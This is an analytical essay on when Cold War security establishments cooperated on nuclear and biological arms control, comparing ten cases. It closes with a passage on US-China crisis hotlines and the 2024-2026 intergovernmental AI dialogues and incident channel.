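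The Americans were then fitting missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, which let one missile strike several targets. To see why this was dangerous, suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos and a warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker who fires all 1,000 destroys about 800 and has none left, while the victim still has 200. If every missile carries ten, the attacker can send two warheads to each silo with only 200 missiles. About 40 of the victim's missiles survive, and the attacker still has 800. The example leaves out submarines, which neither side could reliably find, so a real first strike would still have been close to suicidal. But in a crisis, MIRVs would have given both sides more reason to fire their land-based missiles before losing them.

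A ban on missiles with multiple warheads was possible for a short time. The United States first tested them in August 1968, and the Soviet Union did not test its own until 1973. Satellites could not show how many warheads were under a missile's nose cone, but each country could monitor the other's test flights from outside its borders. A ban on testing would therefore have been fairly easy to verify if it had come before the tests were finished.

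Gerard Smith, who had championed the hotline inside the State Department, led the American delegation and wanted to stop multiple warheads. In April 1970 the Americans proposed a ban on testing and deployment that would have kept the Soviets from ever developing the weapon. It required on-site inspection, which Moscow opposed. The Soviets proposed a ban on production and deployment that left testing free, which would have let them catch up. Neither government tried hard to find a compromise, and the first American missiles with three warheads entered service that June.

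The American military wanted to put multiple warheads on each missile to offset the faster Soviet missile build-up and to overwhelm the missile defences that the Soviets were building around Moscow. The 1972 treaty limited those defences, which greatly weakened the second reason, but the programme continued. This case largely supports critics who say that worst-case reasoning and concern for relative gains obstruct cooperation.

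The United States also kept the weapon because it was nearly finished when the talks opened and was cheaper than building more missiles. Officials also gave it too little thought. Kissinger, who ran the policy, said in 1974 that he wished he had considered more carefully what a world of multiple-warhead missiles would be like. By then the Americans had lost most of the advantage they had protected, because Soviet missiles were larger and could eventually carry more warheads. The ten-warhead SS-18s that Kazakhstan inherited in 1991 were the result.

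### The Soviet biological weapons programme

States agreed to the Biological Weapons Convention, unlike the Baruch Plan, but cooperation under it failed. Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and extended the decision to toxins a few months later. Tucker's *Farewell to Germs* examines how Nixon's administration reached these decisions and some of their unintended consequences. American officials thought the weapons unpredictable and, for a country with nuclear weapons, largely unnecessary. In April 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and many other states signed the convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons.

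The Soviet Union then enlarged its programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise but secretly developed weapons. Belfield, citing the historian Seth Carus, describes the Soviet effort as the largest biological weapons programme ever and the only one with a capacity close to that of nuclear weapons. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected in 1989 and described the programme to the British, and Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

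Soviet officials seem to have assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement. American intelligence may have encouraged this belief. In the 1960s it used double agents to feed Moscow false information about American chemical weapons, and Raymond Garthoff, a retired American diplomat, has argued that the deception extended to biological weapons. If he is right, an operation meant to waste Soviet money helped persuade the Soviets to build the weapons that the convention banned.

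Secrecy then protected the programme from people at home who might have objected, including diplomats who defended Soviet compliance without knowing the truth. The convention did not provide for inspections. A state that suspected a violation could complain to the Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. This makes Baruch's objection to the veto look more reasonable, although no vote could have forced a nuclear power to open its laboratories.

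The Soviet Union had reasons to cheat besides suspicion. It had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, and the institutes and staff were already in place. Soviet biology had fallen far behind because Stalin had backed a false theory of heredity, and ambitious scientists found they could get money for modern genetics by promising new weapons. Cheating was also unlikely to be proven.

The case also shows a problem with Sears's evidence. He studied the convention from 1968 to 1972, and when it was signed it could reasonably be considered a success. His study ends before the 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, which a longer study would have had to explain.

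### Arsenals after the hotline

The two countries had fewer than 20 atomic bombs between them in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959, according to the figures that Zaidi and Dafoe reproduce. The totals kept rising after risk reduction began. The American numbers below come from the government's declassified count, and the Soviet ones are outside estimates:

| Year | United States | Soviet Union | Together |
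|---|---|---|---|
| 1963, hotline and test ban | about 28,100 | about 4,200 | about 32,000 |
| 1972, naval rules and arms agreements | about 26,500 | about 15,000 | about 41,500 |
| 1986, the peak | about 23,300 | 40,000 to 45,000 | 63,000 to 68,000 |

At their height, the weapons amounted to several tonnes of TNT for every person on the planet, as Global Governance Forum (2024) puts it.

The American total peaked around 1967 and then fell as the armed forces retired old short-range and air-defence warheads, though the new missiles kept increasing the number of strategic warheads. Nearly all the overall growth was Soviet. Soviet leaders had faced a much larger American arsenal in the Cuban missile crisis and spent the next two decades catching up with it and then passing it.

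The dates give little support to the theory that risk reduction contributed to this growth because leaders who feared accidents less felt free to build more weapons. The Soviet build-up had begun before 1963 and had obvious causes of its own. Risk reduction did not slow the growth of arsenals, but its designers had never claimed it would.

If the hotline and the naval rules had together halved a yearly 1 per cent risk of nuclear war, the risk over a century would have fallen from about 63 per cent to about 39. That would be a very large benefit, but according to the lock-in argument it would also make the remaining risk easier for each generation to accept. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, similarly complains that the international order put maintaining the nuclear order ahead of the threat that nuclear war poses to humanity. Anyone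 who prefers a riskier world in the hope that it would frighten governments into disarming has to explain why the missile crisis did not have that effect.

### Making the rivalry safer, or ending it

A plausible reading of the Cold War is that security establishments accepted measures that made the rivalry safer and resisted those that would have ended it. The record of Admiral Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, fits this reading well. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Reagan proposed to Gorbachev that their countries eliminate all ballistic missiles within ten years. Crowe told Reagan soon afterwards that this would put the nation's security at high risk. Less than three years later, Crowe signed the agreement on dangerous military activities.

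The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty fits this pattern less well, because both countries gave up most of a weapon that parts of their armed forces wanted. The Pentagon conceded less than it seemed to, since it might have lost its system anyway. The Senate had approved one in 1969 only when the vice president broke a tie. In 1972 the Chiefs set conditions for their support, as they had in 1963, and asked for new strategic weapons. But the treaty shows that a security establishment could accept a limit on a major weapon while the rivalry continued.

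Missiles with multiple warheads are a bigger problem for this reading. A ban would have left the rivalry in place and each country with more than a thousand missiles, but it would have given both less reason to fire first in a crisis, which was the purpose of risk reduction. Smith argued for the ban, as he had for the hotline. The hotline had not required the American military to give up a weapon, but the ban would have stopped one that was nearly ready to deploy.

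## Which conditions explain when security establishments cooperated?

Gerard Smith championed both the hotline and a ban on multiple warheads, but got only the hotline. The security framing was much the same for both proposals, so it cannot explain why one succeeded and the other failed.

Six conditions might explain when security establishments cooperated: a shared danger, a small loss of advantage, verifiable terms, direct professional contact, a domestic settlement, and acceptance that the rivalry would continue.

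### Where the conditions come from

In 1961 Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined arms control as any military cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, calls this the most generally accepted definition. It assumes that both sides want to avoid some danger, but they can remain enemies. Schelling had argued a year earlier that such measures were compatible with a national military policy and might eventually win the support of the armed services.

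Rousseau's story of the stag hunt helps explain why a shared interest is often not enough for cooperation. Hunters who work together catch a stag, but if one runs after a rabbit, the others go hungry. All of them prefer the stag, yet each may chase the rabbit for fear that another will. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, used the story to work out when states cooperate. Suppose a government values mutual cooperation at 4, cheating while the other side cooperates at 3, neither side cooperating at 2, and cooperating alone at 0. It should cooperate only if it thinks the other side is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. If cooperating alone is worth 1 instead of 0, the other side need only be more than 50% likely to cooperate. If neither side cooperating is also worth only 1, because it may end in a war nobody wants, the government should cooperate if there is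 any chance that the other side will.

The numbers are invented, but the hotline resembles the last case. A government that installed teleprinters and never got a reply would have lost almost nothing, and the missile crisis had shown the danger of having no direct line. Jervis thought the best situation for cooperation was one in which a state suffers little if others cheat and a great deal if cooperation collapses.

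Jervis added that leaders act on how vulnerable they feel. Leaders who value security above everything else find the prospect of being cheated intolerable, so they react to even slight threats. This is the critics' complaint about security framing, put in game-theoretic terms. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway near the Afghan border, where Russia might build one too. The memorandum compared three outcomes but left out the possibility that neither country would build.

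### Enough to reassure, too much to reveal

Jervis's third way to make cooperation more likely is to strengthen each side's expectation that the other will cooperate, which verification can do. But Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of cheating alone cannot explain why states seldom limit their arms, since a state could always prove its honesty by letting inspectors in, and they ask why states don't do so.

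In their model, one state can secretly try to build a new weapon. Each attempt costs k and has a probability λ of success. If the attempt fails, the other state detects it with probability τ. G is what the weapon would be worth to the cheating state, over and above what it would get if caught. S is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race, and δ is the weight they give to the next period compared with this one. A deal without inspections can hold only if

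δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The left side is the reward the cheating state could lose, multiplied by its chance of being caught. The right side is the expected gain from cheating, minus the cost. With δ = 0.9, λ = 0.1, k = 0.1, S = 1 and G = 5, the other state must have at least a 32 per cent chance of detecting a failed attempt. If the weapon is worth 8 to the cheating state instead of 5, the required chance rises to about 65 per cent.

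When satellites and spies cannot check compliance well enough, inspectors can help, but they also see things that have nothing to do with the agreement. The inspected state then has to worry that the other will use what it learns to attack or outbuild it. A deal is therefore possible only if the openness needed to reassure one side is no more than the other can safely allow. Better sensors therefore do not always help. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that information collected to check an agreement can also give a military advantage.

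Coe and Vaynman found that the need for inspection hindered arms control well before the nuclear age. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies and newspapers to count. They never limited armies or air forces, because civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to military production and only inspectors could have monitored this. The British Admiralty opposed inspection because some of its stocks had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", and British officials feared that France would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

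In Coe and Vaynman's account of Iraq in the 1990s, Saddam Hussein blocked inspectors from his palaces and his security service because the United States was trying to overthrow him and could have used what the inspectors saw. American officials took his refusals as evidence that he was hiding weapons, which he no longer had.

The remaining two conditions have less theory behind them. The case for direct professional contact rests mainly on the two navies' experience and on Ding's argument about complex technology. A domestic settlement is a bargain, such as the Joint Chiefs' four safeguards in 1963, that reconciles the armed services and the legislature to an agreement. Coe and Vaynman doubt that it is a separate condition. They think domestic quarrels over arms control are so bitter mainly because no inspection scheme can both satisfy the sceptics and protect the country's secrets.

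### Ten cases

The table compares the five measures with five failures. As far as the documents allow, the entries reflect what officials knew or expected before the outcome.

| Case | Shared danger | Small loss of advantage | Checkable terms | Earlier professional contact | Domestic settlement | Rivalry accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Succeeded** | | | | | | |
| Hotline, 1963 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
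| Limited test ban, 1963 | partly | disputed | yes | little | yes | yes |
| Incidents at sea, 1972 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Idea of locks for Moscow, 1962–63 | yes | yes | nothing to check | little | not needed | yes |
| Nunn–Lugar, from 1991 | yes | mostly | partly | yes | yes | rivalry had faded |
| **Failed** | | | | | | |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | yes | no | no | no | doubtful | no |
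| Comprehensive test ban, 1958–63 | partly | no | no | some | no | yes |
| Ban on multiple warheads, 1970 | yes | no | yes | little | no | yes |
| Biological weapons ban, after 1972 | weak | not for Moscow | no | no | only in Washington | yes |
| Locks for China, 1990s | yes | no | nothing to check | yes | no | yes |

A historian could dispute several entries. The locks count as a success only because the Americans passed on the idea, and the biological weapons ban counts as a failure because the Soviet Union signed it and then violated it.

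The size of the expected loss best distinguishes the successes from the failures. Every failed proposal would have required at least one government to give up something it wanted to keep, such as the atomic monopoly or the know-how of its weapons laboratories. Most of the successes required governments to give up little. The limited test ban is the exception, because the Joint Chiefs expected to lose by it while Kennedy and McNamara did not. Kennedy's view prevailed because he had the final say.

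Verifiability matters less on its own. The Americans and Soviets could have monitored a ban on testing multiple warheads but did not agree on one. The United States did not need to check what the Soviets did with the idea of a lock, since it lost nothing if they ignored it. Both cases fit Coe and Vaynman's formula, in which the monitoring a deal needs depends on how much a side could gain by cheating. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections despite a strong temptation to cheat, and the Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale.

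A domestic settlement is also more common among the successes, but that may be because officials worked harder to build one for agreements they expected to sign. Nunn–Lugar is the best evidence that a settlement itself helps cooperation. The proposal failed when presented as foreign aid, and a smaller version passed when presented as defence. The China exchanges suggest that losing domestic support can undermine cooperation, because Congress turned against them while the scientists still wanted to continue.

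Shared danger appears in both groups. It seems close to necessary, since the biological weapons agreement, the only one with a weak shared danger, was the one a party broke. But shared danger does not determine who bears the burden of reducing it. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* describes a trade-off between the benefit of cooperating and each party's wish for the best position, and says both parties must first be open to a deal. A crisis can produce that openness. The historian Lawrence Freedman summarizes an older argument that leaders might reach an understanding during a crisis, perhaps too late, or negotiate one beforehand in calmer times. The hotline came between the two, since the 1962 crisis made the danger vivid and negotiators then had time to settle the details of the cables and tapes.

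The evidence does not show that security establishments needed earlier professional contact to reach an agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the hotline and the naval rules without it, while Chinese and American laboratories had years of visits and still could not work together on locks. Contact seems to matter more after an agreement is reached. Naval officers who met every year kept their agreement working through the early 1980s, and the Nunn–Lugar laboratories started faster because their scientists had already measured each other's explosions.

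Accepting that the rivalry would continue doesn't separate the successes from the failures either, since the governments accepted it in four of the five failures. This condition mainly explains why ambitious schemes such as the Baruch Plan failed, and the size of the loss already explains that.

### The same rivals, different terms

Comparing proposals that the same governments considered at nearly the same time gives better evidence than counting entries. In 1963 Kennedy and Khrushchev could not agree on a comprehensive test ban but signed a partial one. In 1972 the two navies accepted rules for surface ships but left out submerged submarines. In 1984 Moscow agreed to put fax machines on the hotline but refused a separate link between the two militaries. In each pair, neither government saw the other as less of a threat when it considered the successful proposal. The proposals differed in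 what they required each side to give up or in how much checking they needed.

Coe and Vaynman make a similar comparison for the 1987 INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States asked for inspections "anytime, anywhere". Soviet officials thought this would expose their weapons, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors might see stealth technology. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the Americans proposed continuous inspection at one factory, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. The Soviet leadership concluded that its generals were resisting inspectors mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

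The INF comparison is weaker than it looks because Gorbachev came to power between the two rounds. A similar problem affects Coe and Vaynman's other Cold War pair. A proposed freeze on missile numbers failed in 1964, but the two governments agreed on limits in 1972, when satellites could count missile silos. By then the Soviets had also largely caught up in long-range missiles, whereas a freeze in 1964 would have left them far behind. Either better satellites or the smaller disadvantage to the Soviets could explain the 1972 agreement.

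These comparisons suggest that negotiators partly determine whether the loss is small and the terms can be checked. They can drop from an agreement the weapon that one side will not give up, or find a sensor that reveals only one fact. The drawback is that the most dangerous subjects, such as submarines trailing each other in 1972, tend to be left out.

### Was it détente?

Critics might reply that the two governments cooperated when they relaxed the security framing. *Reconstructing desecuritisation* (Hansen, 2011) traces the idea of desecuritization to Wæver's writing on détente in the 1980s. Wæver thought the East–West conflict could only be managed, not solved, in the foreseeable future, and that neither side would permit change until it felt the other recognized its position. Western governments and activists who talked about détente and human rights instead of security could reassure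 Eastern leaders that reform would not endanger them, which would leave dissidents more room.

Hansen calls this form of desecuritization "change through stabilisation", in which people stop discussing an issue in terms of security but the larger conflict remains in the background. She distinguishes it from replacement, in which a new threat takes the place of an old one; rearticulation, in which the parties resolve the threat; and silencing, in which an issue disappears from public argument.

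A looming conflict describes the whole period from 1963 to 1984 well, but the rest of the explanation fits the record poorly. The hotline came eight months after the missile crisis, and the Joint Chiefs endorsed the test ban in a document where they called communism a mortal danger. The agreement to add fax machines to the hotline came when relations were at their worst in twenty years. Nunn–Lugar moved in the opposite direction, from foreign aid into defence. An article in the online magazine War on the Rocks also concludes from a wider set of cases that arms control is possible in tense periods as well as in better ones.

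The naval agreement is the strongest candidate for desecuritization, because officers came to treat near-collisions as a question of seamanship. Encounters at sea became routine matters instead of emergencies, but the officers made this change in closed meetings, without the public debate that Wæver wanted. Hansen notes that making an issue purely technical takes it out of ordinary political bargaining, much as security framing does.

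Détente still explains part of the record. It gave the naval talks a deadline, and the Soviet navy wanted the recognition that Wæver described. Hansen also identifies a drawback of change through stabilization, which tends to preserve the existing system. Wæver thought that Western governments should not directly support opposition groups in the East. Risk reduction was similarly conservative, since it made it safer for both countries to keep their enormous arsenals.

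### Scientists and campaigners

Another explanation mainly credits people outside the security establishment. In 1992 the political scientist Emanuel Adler argued that American strategists and scientists had formed an "epistemic community", a network of experts who shared values, causal beliefs and policy goals. In his account, they developed the idea of arms control, persuaded their own government and passed the idea on to Soviet counterparts, which helped make the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty possible. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) follows scientists and activists who worked across the two blocs. Evangelista argues that because Soviet power was so centralized, a scientist with access to the top leader could change policy quickly. In the United States, people with new ideas could reach officials more easily but had to persuade many more of them.

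The test ban best supports the explanation that pressure from the public and scientists led to cooperation, since alarm over fallout created the demand for it. Jess Gorkin's readers also campaigned for the hotline. But no popular movement demanded rules for warships, and scientists also worked on efforts that failed. Oppenheimer and his colleagues wrote much of the plan that Baruch took to the United Nations, and the directors of American weapons laboratories wanted to work with China.

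Adler's experts are also hard to separate from the security establishment. Schelling was working for the Defense Department when he promoted the hotline there, and Ashton Carter took his study of the Soviet arsenal to the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee. People at the edge of government often supplied the idea, and sometimes the pressure, while soldiers and officials decided which version they could accept. Evangelista's argument is stronger for Moscow in the 1980s. In 1986, two years before the governments' joint experiment, the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American group, set up instruments near the Soviet test site under an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. But the scientists could not have gone there without Gorbachev's support.

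### Competing by agreement

Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, warns against treating negotiations as proof that states have become more cooperative, because states often use them to compete. He links three purposes of arms control to three beliefs about the causes of war. People who blame arms makers and the military want disarmament. Those who blame particular weapons, especially ones that reward striking first, want stability. Those who blame aggressive states want advantage, so they seek agreements that restrict the aggressor more than their own side. In the interwar naval treaties, for example, the United States and Britain imposed a ten-to-six ratio on Japan.

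Competitive motives appear in nearly all ten cases. McNamara thought the test ban would preserve the American lead, and both governments hoped to use it against China. The American navy kept its freedom to watch Soviet ships closely. Even under Nunn–Lugar, the United States was paying to destroy missiles aimed at it. Competitive motives were also present in the failures, so they can't explain which proposals succeeded. Coe and Vaynman add that a state seeking superiority should prefer to get it as cheaply as possible, so wanting an advantage doesn't rule out a deal.

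Maurer argues that successful agreements have usually served several purposes at once, and that supporters may expect their benefits at different times. The test ban treaty won support from both protesters who saw it as a step towards disarmament and officials who expected it to protect the American lead. This disagreement about its purpose may have made the treaty easier to ratify.

Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, is more sceptical. She argues that for a century Americans have believed that agreements would benefit both sides and that other states would faithfully keep them, and that this belief has repeatedly put the United States at a disadvantage. The Soviet biological weapons programme is strong evidence for her view. Her argument is harder to apply to the hotline or the naval rules, because the Soviets had so little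 to gain by breaking them.

Vaynman instead explains cooperation by political upheaval. Suppose a government signs nothing because it is 90 per cent sure that its rival would cheat. If a change of leadership in the rival state lowers that estimate to 50 per cent, a deal with intrusive monitoring may be worth the risk, even if nobody knows whether the new leader is more trustworthy. This explanation fits the INF Treaty and partly fits 1991. It does not explain the hotline, the test ban or the naval talks, which the two governments agreed to when their leaders had been in office for some time.

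### Naming the rival, naming the danger

The hotline, the test ban and the naval agreement contradict the critics' strong claim, that security framing makes cooperation impossible. Their weaker claim is that it makes cooperation slower and easier to break. The naval agreement outlasted détente, so it is doubtful that security framing made that agreement easier to break. The evidence is not enough to determine whether security framing slows cooperation, because almost no nuclear issue was ever handled as ordinary politics.

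The middle version holds in an amended form. Security establishments cooperated when the people with the final say thought the loss was small, and when cheating would either be detected or gain little. The Anti-Ballistic Missile and INF treaties fit this poorly, since both sides gave up weapons that parts of their armed forces wanted. Leaders could sometimes impose a larger loss, though in 1972 the American armed forces were compensated with new weapons.

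Officials named the rival as a threat in almost every case, successful or not, so that framing predicts very little about the outcome. Naming the danger itself predicts somewhat better. It was part of the argument for all five successes, but also for the Baruch Plan and the ban on multiple warheads, which failed. The best evidence that framing matters comes from two cases in which the framing changed first and the policy followed: Nunn–Lugar in 1991, and the exchanges with Chinese laboratories in 1999, when the fear of spies prevailed over the fear of accidents. But the size of the expected loss predicts the outcomes better than either framing does.

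The dangers that led to agreements were usually narrow, such as a delayed letter or a collision at sea, and officials could propose a specific remedy for each. Baruch, by contrast, offered a choice between world control and world destruction, which gave Soviet officials no smaller step to accept.

### How much ten cases can prove

The case against the strong version is secure because a single counterexample refutes a claim of impossibility. Claims about what makes cooperation likely need much more evidence. Six conditions that can each be present or absent allow 64 combinations, and ten cases cover at most ten. Changing two or three entries in the table would alter the ranking of checkable terms and domestic settlement, but probably not the importance of a small loss.

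The cases are also related, so the five successes are not independent results. Nine of the ten cases involve Moscow, and some of the same people worked on more than one. Smith worked on the hotline and on multiple warheads, and John Warner negotiated the naval agreement before pressing in the Senate for better crisis communications. Each successful agreement also gave the next negotiators a precedent.

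Vaynman's data are a larger sample, covering about 225 arms control agreements since 1713. But they include only agreements that states reached, so they cannot show how often security officials rejected a proposed agreement.

Most of the cases also come from a period when each government could destroy the other and neither expected that to change soon. Some strategic agreements depended partly on accepting this vulnerability, according to another article in War on the Rocks. The closest case to a government with a decisive technical lead is the United States in 1946, when it alone had the bomb. It offered to give up its weapons, but only after every other country had submitted to control.

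## What happened when the United States and China tried similar measures?

Nearly all the cases so far involved Moscow, so they may reflect habits that Americans and Soviets developed with each other. Since 1998 the United States and China have set up their own versions of the hotline and the naval agreement, and these have repeatedly failed in crises. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to add an incident channel for AI, a line for warning each other of a serious accident or loss of control.

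### Copies of the Cold War tools

In March 1996 China fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan, the self-governing island it claims, and the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area. In January 1998 the American and Chinese defence ministers signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. It committed their armed forces only to regular meetings about safety at sea, whereas the US–Soviet agreement of 1972 had contained rules for captains. Also in 1998, Washington and Beijing set up a direct line between their presidents.

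A telephone link between the Pentagon and the Chinese defence ministry followed in 2008. In 2014 the two defence ministries signed memoranda on giving notice of major military activities and on how warships should behave when they met, and a year later they added rules for aircraft. Most of the content, such as keeping a safe distance and not simulating attacks, resembled the 1972 US–Soviet agreement. But the 2014 rules were voluntary, unlike the US–Soviet agreement, which was binding.

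### Unanswered calls

The presidential line failed its first important test. In May 1999, during NATO's war against Serbia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The United States called the bombing a mistake, and President Bill Clinton tried to telephone President Jiang Zemin to explain. Schelling had wanted a hotline for this kind of explanation, but Jiang did not take the call for several days.

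On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft about 70 miles from Hainan, an island in southern China. The fighter's pilot died. The damaged EP-3 landed on Hainan without permission, and the Chinese held its 24 crew for eleven days. The American ambassador, a retired admiral who had dealt with Chinese commanders for years, could not reach anyone in authority for hours. Diplomats settled the matter with a letter in which the United States said it was very sorry for the pilot's death and for the unauthorized landing. The 1998 agreement had no rule on how close an intercepting fighter could fly, and it did little to end the crisis. The two militaries met under the agreement in Guam that September to discuss the collision.

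The rules of 2014 and 2015 did not stop dangerous encounters either. In 2018 a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of the American destroyer *Decatur* in the South China Sea. In October 2023 the Pentagon said that Chinese aircraft had made more than 180 risky intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. These are American figures, and American officials decided which intercepts counted as risky.

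Beijing has also cancelled or refused talks as a form of protest. After House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, the Chinese foreign ministry cancelled talks between theatre commanders, talks on defence policy and the maritime consultations. It also suspended cooperation on climate change, drugs and other subjects. Six months later an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Washington called it a spy balloon, and Beijing said it was a weather balloon that had blown off course. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart the same day. The Chinese defence ministry refused, saying the Americans had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. The militaries began talking again after President Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in California in November 2023, and the maritime consultations resumed the following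 April.

The US–China maritime consultations were easier to break off than the annual review between the American and Soviet navies, which supports the weak version of the critics' claim. But they resumed each time. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren treat them as a precedent for AI, arguing that the two countries can sustain talks about shared risks when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow, and both see some value in taking part. That is fair for routine business, but in 2001 and 2023 the Americans needed an answer within hours.

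### Why Beijing is cautious

Chinese officials' first objection is that the rules would make American surveillance safer. American ships and aircraft regularly collect intelligence close to the Chinese coast, often inside the zone of up to 200 nautical miles in which China controls fishing and mining. The United States holds that anyone may sail and fly there, but China holds that military surveillance in the zone threatens its security, so agreeing on rules for it would imply that the Americans have a right to be there. Chinese officers have compared such measures to giving a speeding driver a seat belt, which makes him comfortable enough to keep speeding.

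Li Shangfu, then the defence minister, put the argument bluntly at a conference in Singapore in June 2023. A Chinese warship had just cut in front of an American destroyer in the Taiwan Strait. Li said that foreign warships and aircraft could prevent such incidents by staying away from other countries' territory. He had refused to meet Austin at the conference, partly because he was under American sanctions.

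Soviet ships trailed American carriers and waited off American bases, so safety rules protected Soviet spying as well as American spying. Along the Chinese coast, most of the close surveillance is American. Both China and the United States would gain from fewer collisions, but the rules would also make it easier for the United States to watch China. In terms of Grieco's formula, a rule that brought nearly equal gains in 1972 would bring unequal gains now.

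The other main objection is to transparency, which Chinese strategists have long argued favours the stronger side. A strong country can safely show its forces, since a rival who sees them is likely to be deterred, while a weaker country relies partly on its enemy not knowing what would survive an attack. The American government estimated in 2023 that China had about 500 operational nuclear warheads, while the United States had about 1,770 deployed, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The strategists' argument helps explain Beijing's long resistance to nuclear arms talks. Khrushchev had refused inspectors for much the same reason.

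Beijing also sees communication as dependent on a good relationship, and withdraws it to show that the relationship has been damaged. American officials tend to think that talks matter most when relations are bad. Xiao Qian draws a similar contrast between Chinese and Western ideas of trust.

Some Americans were just as reluctant. Pedrozo compared the 1972 agreement with a possible US–Chinese one and opposed making it. He argued that it would raise the standing of China's navy, which was not yet a global one, and that Beijing would use it to push American ships out of waters where they had a right to be.

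### Geneva and Lima

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions on their technology. Both sides published accounts of the meeting, but they reached no major agreement. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the meeting more as preparation for later talks than as an attempt to get immediate results.

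In August 2024 Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, met Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, in Beijing. The Chinese account of the meeting mentioned a second round of AI talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, but that round did not take place while Biden was in office.

When Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. The Chinese government's summary contained the same point. The two leaders also said that both countries should develop military AI prudently. Asia Financial called the agreement a first for the two countries on either nuclear arms or AI, after Washington had pressed Beijing for months to talk about nuclear weapons.

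The Lima statement probably required neither government to give up anything it wanted, since no nuclear power is known to want a machine to decide on a launch. The leaders did not say what human control requires, for example whether an officer who has four minutes to approve a computer's recommendation is in control. They also did not set up a body to define it.

### From Beijing to Washington

After President Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the two governments held no official AI talks for more than a year. When he visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to resume them. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced the decision on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). More than two years had passed since Geneva. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) found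 this gap remarkable, given how quickly AI had developed and how many incidents it had caused.

A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of expert comments, argues that China's interest had grown because Beijing had begun to worry about American AI systems that are good at hacking. American firms could build such systems and keep them from Chinese users, while Chinese telephone networks and infrastructure stayed exposed. China's usual argument is that a weaker country has reasons to hide its warheads, but a weaker country also has reasons to want warning when a rival's software breaks into its networks. The contributor adds that Beijing sees AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, as a chance to overtake the United States, so it wants rules but also wants to develop AI quickly.

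Before the formal talks, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, met the Chinese science minister, Yin Hejun, at a G20 gathering in North Carolina, where both countries signed a set of principles for emerging technologies, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*. Then, in September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first talks of the new series, alongside trade negotiations. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive.

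The AI talks differ from the hotline and the naval rules, in which the armed forces took part directly. Bessent is the US Treasury secretary, and He is in charge of trade policy. The Taiwanese newspaper UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that preparations for the next round also went through the trade mechanism. Military and intelligence officials may be advising the two men, but neither government has given those officials a public role.

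### Two texts, one channel

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the two leaders met (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The White House published the result on the last day of the visit, and the State Council, China's cabinet, published its own version the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both.

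| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | the two countries "established" it | the two sides agreed on its establishment |
| Purpose | exchange views on risks and benefits | exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | by November 2026 | in November 2026 |
| Channel | agreed to establish one for SI incidents | agreed to establish one for AI incidents |

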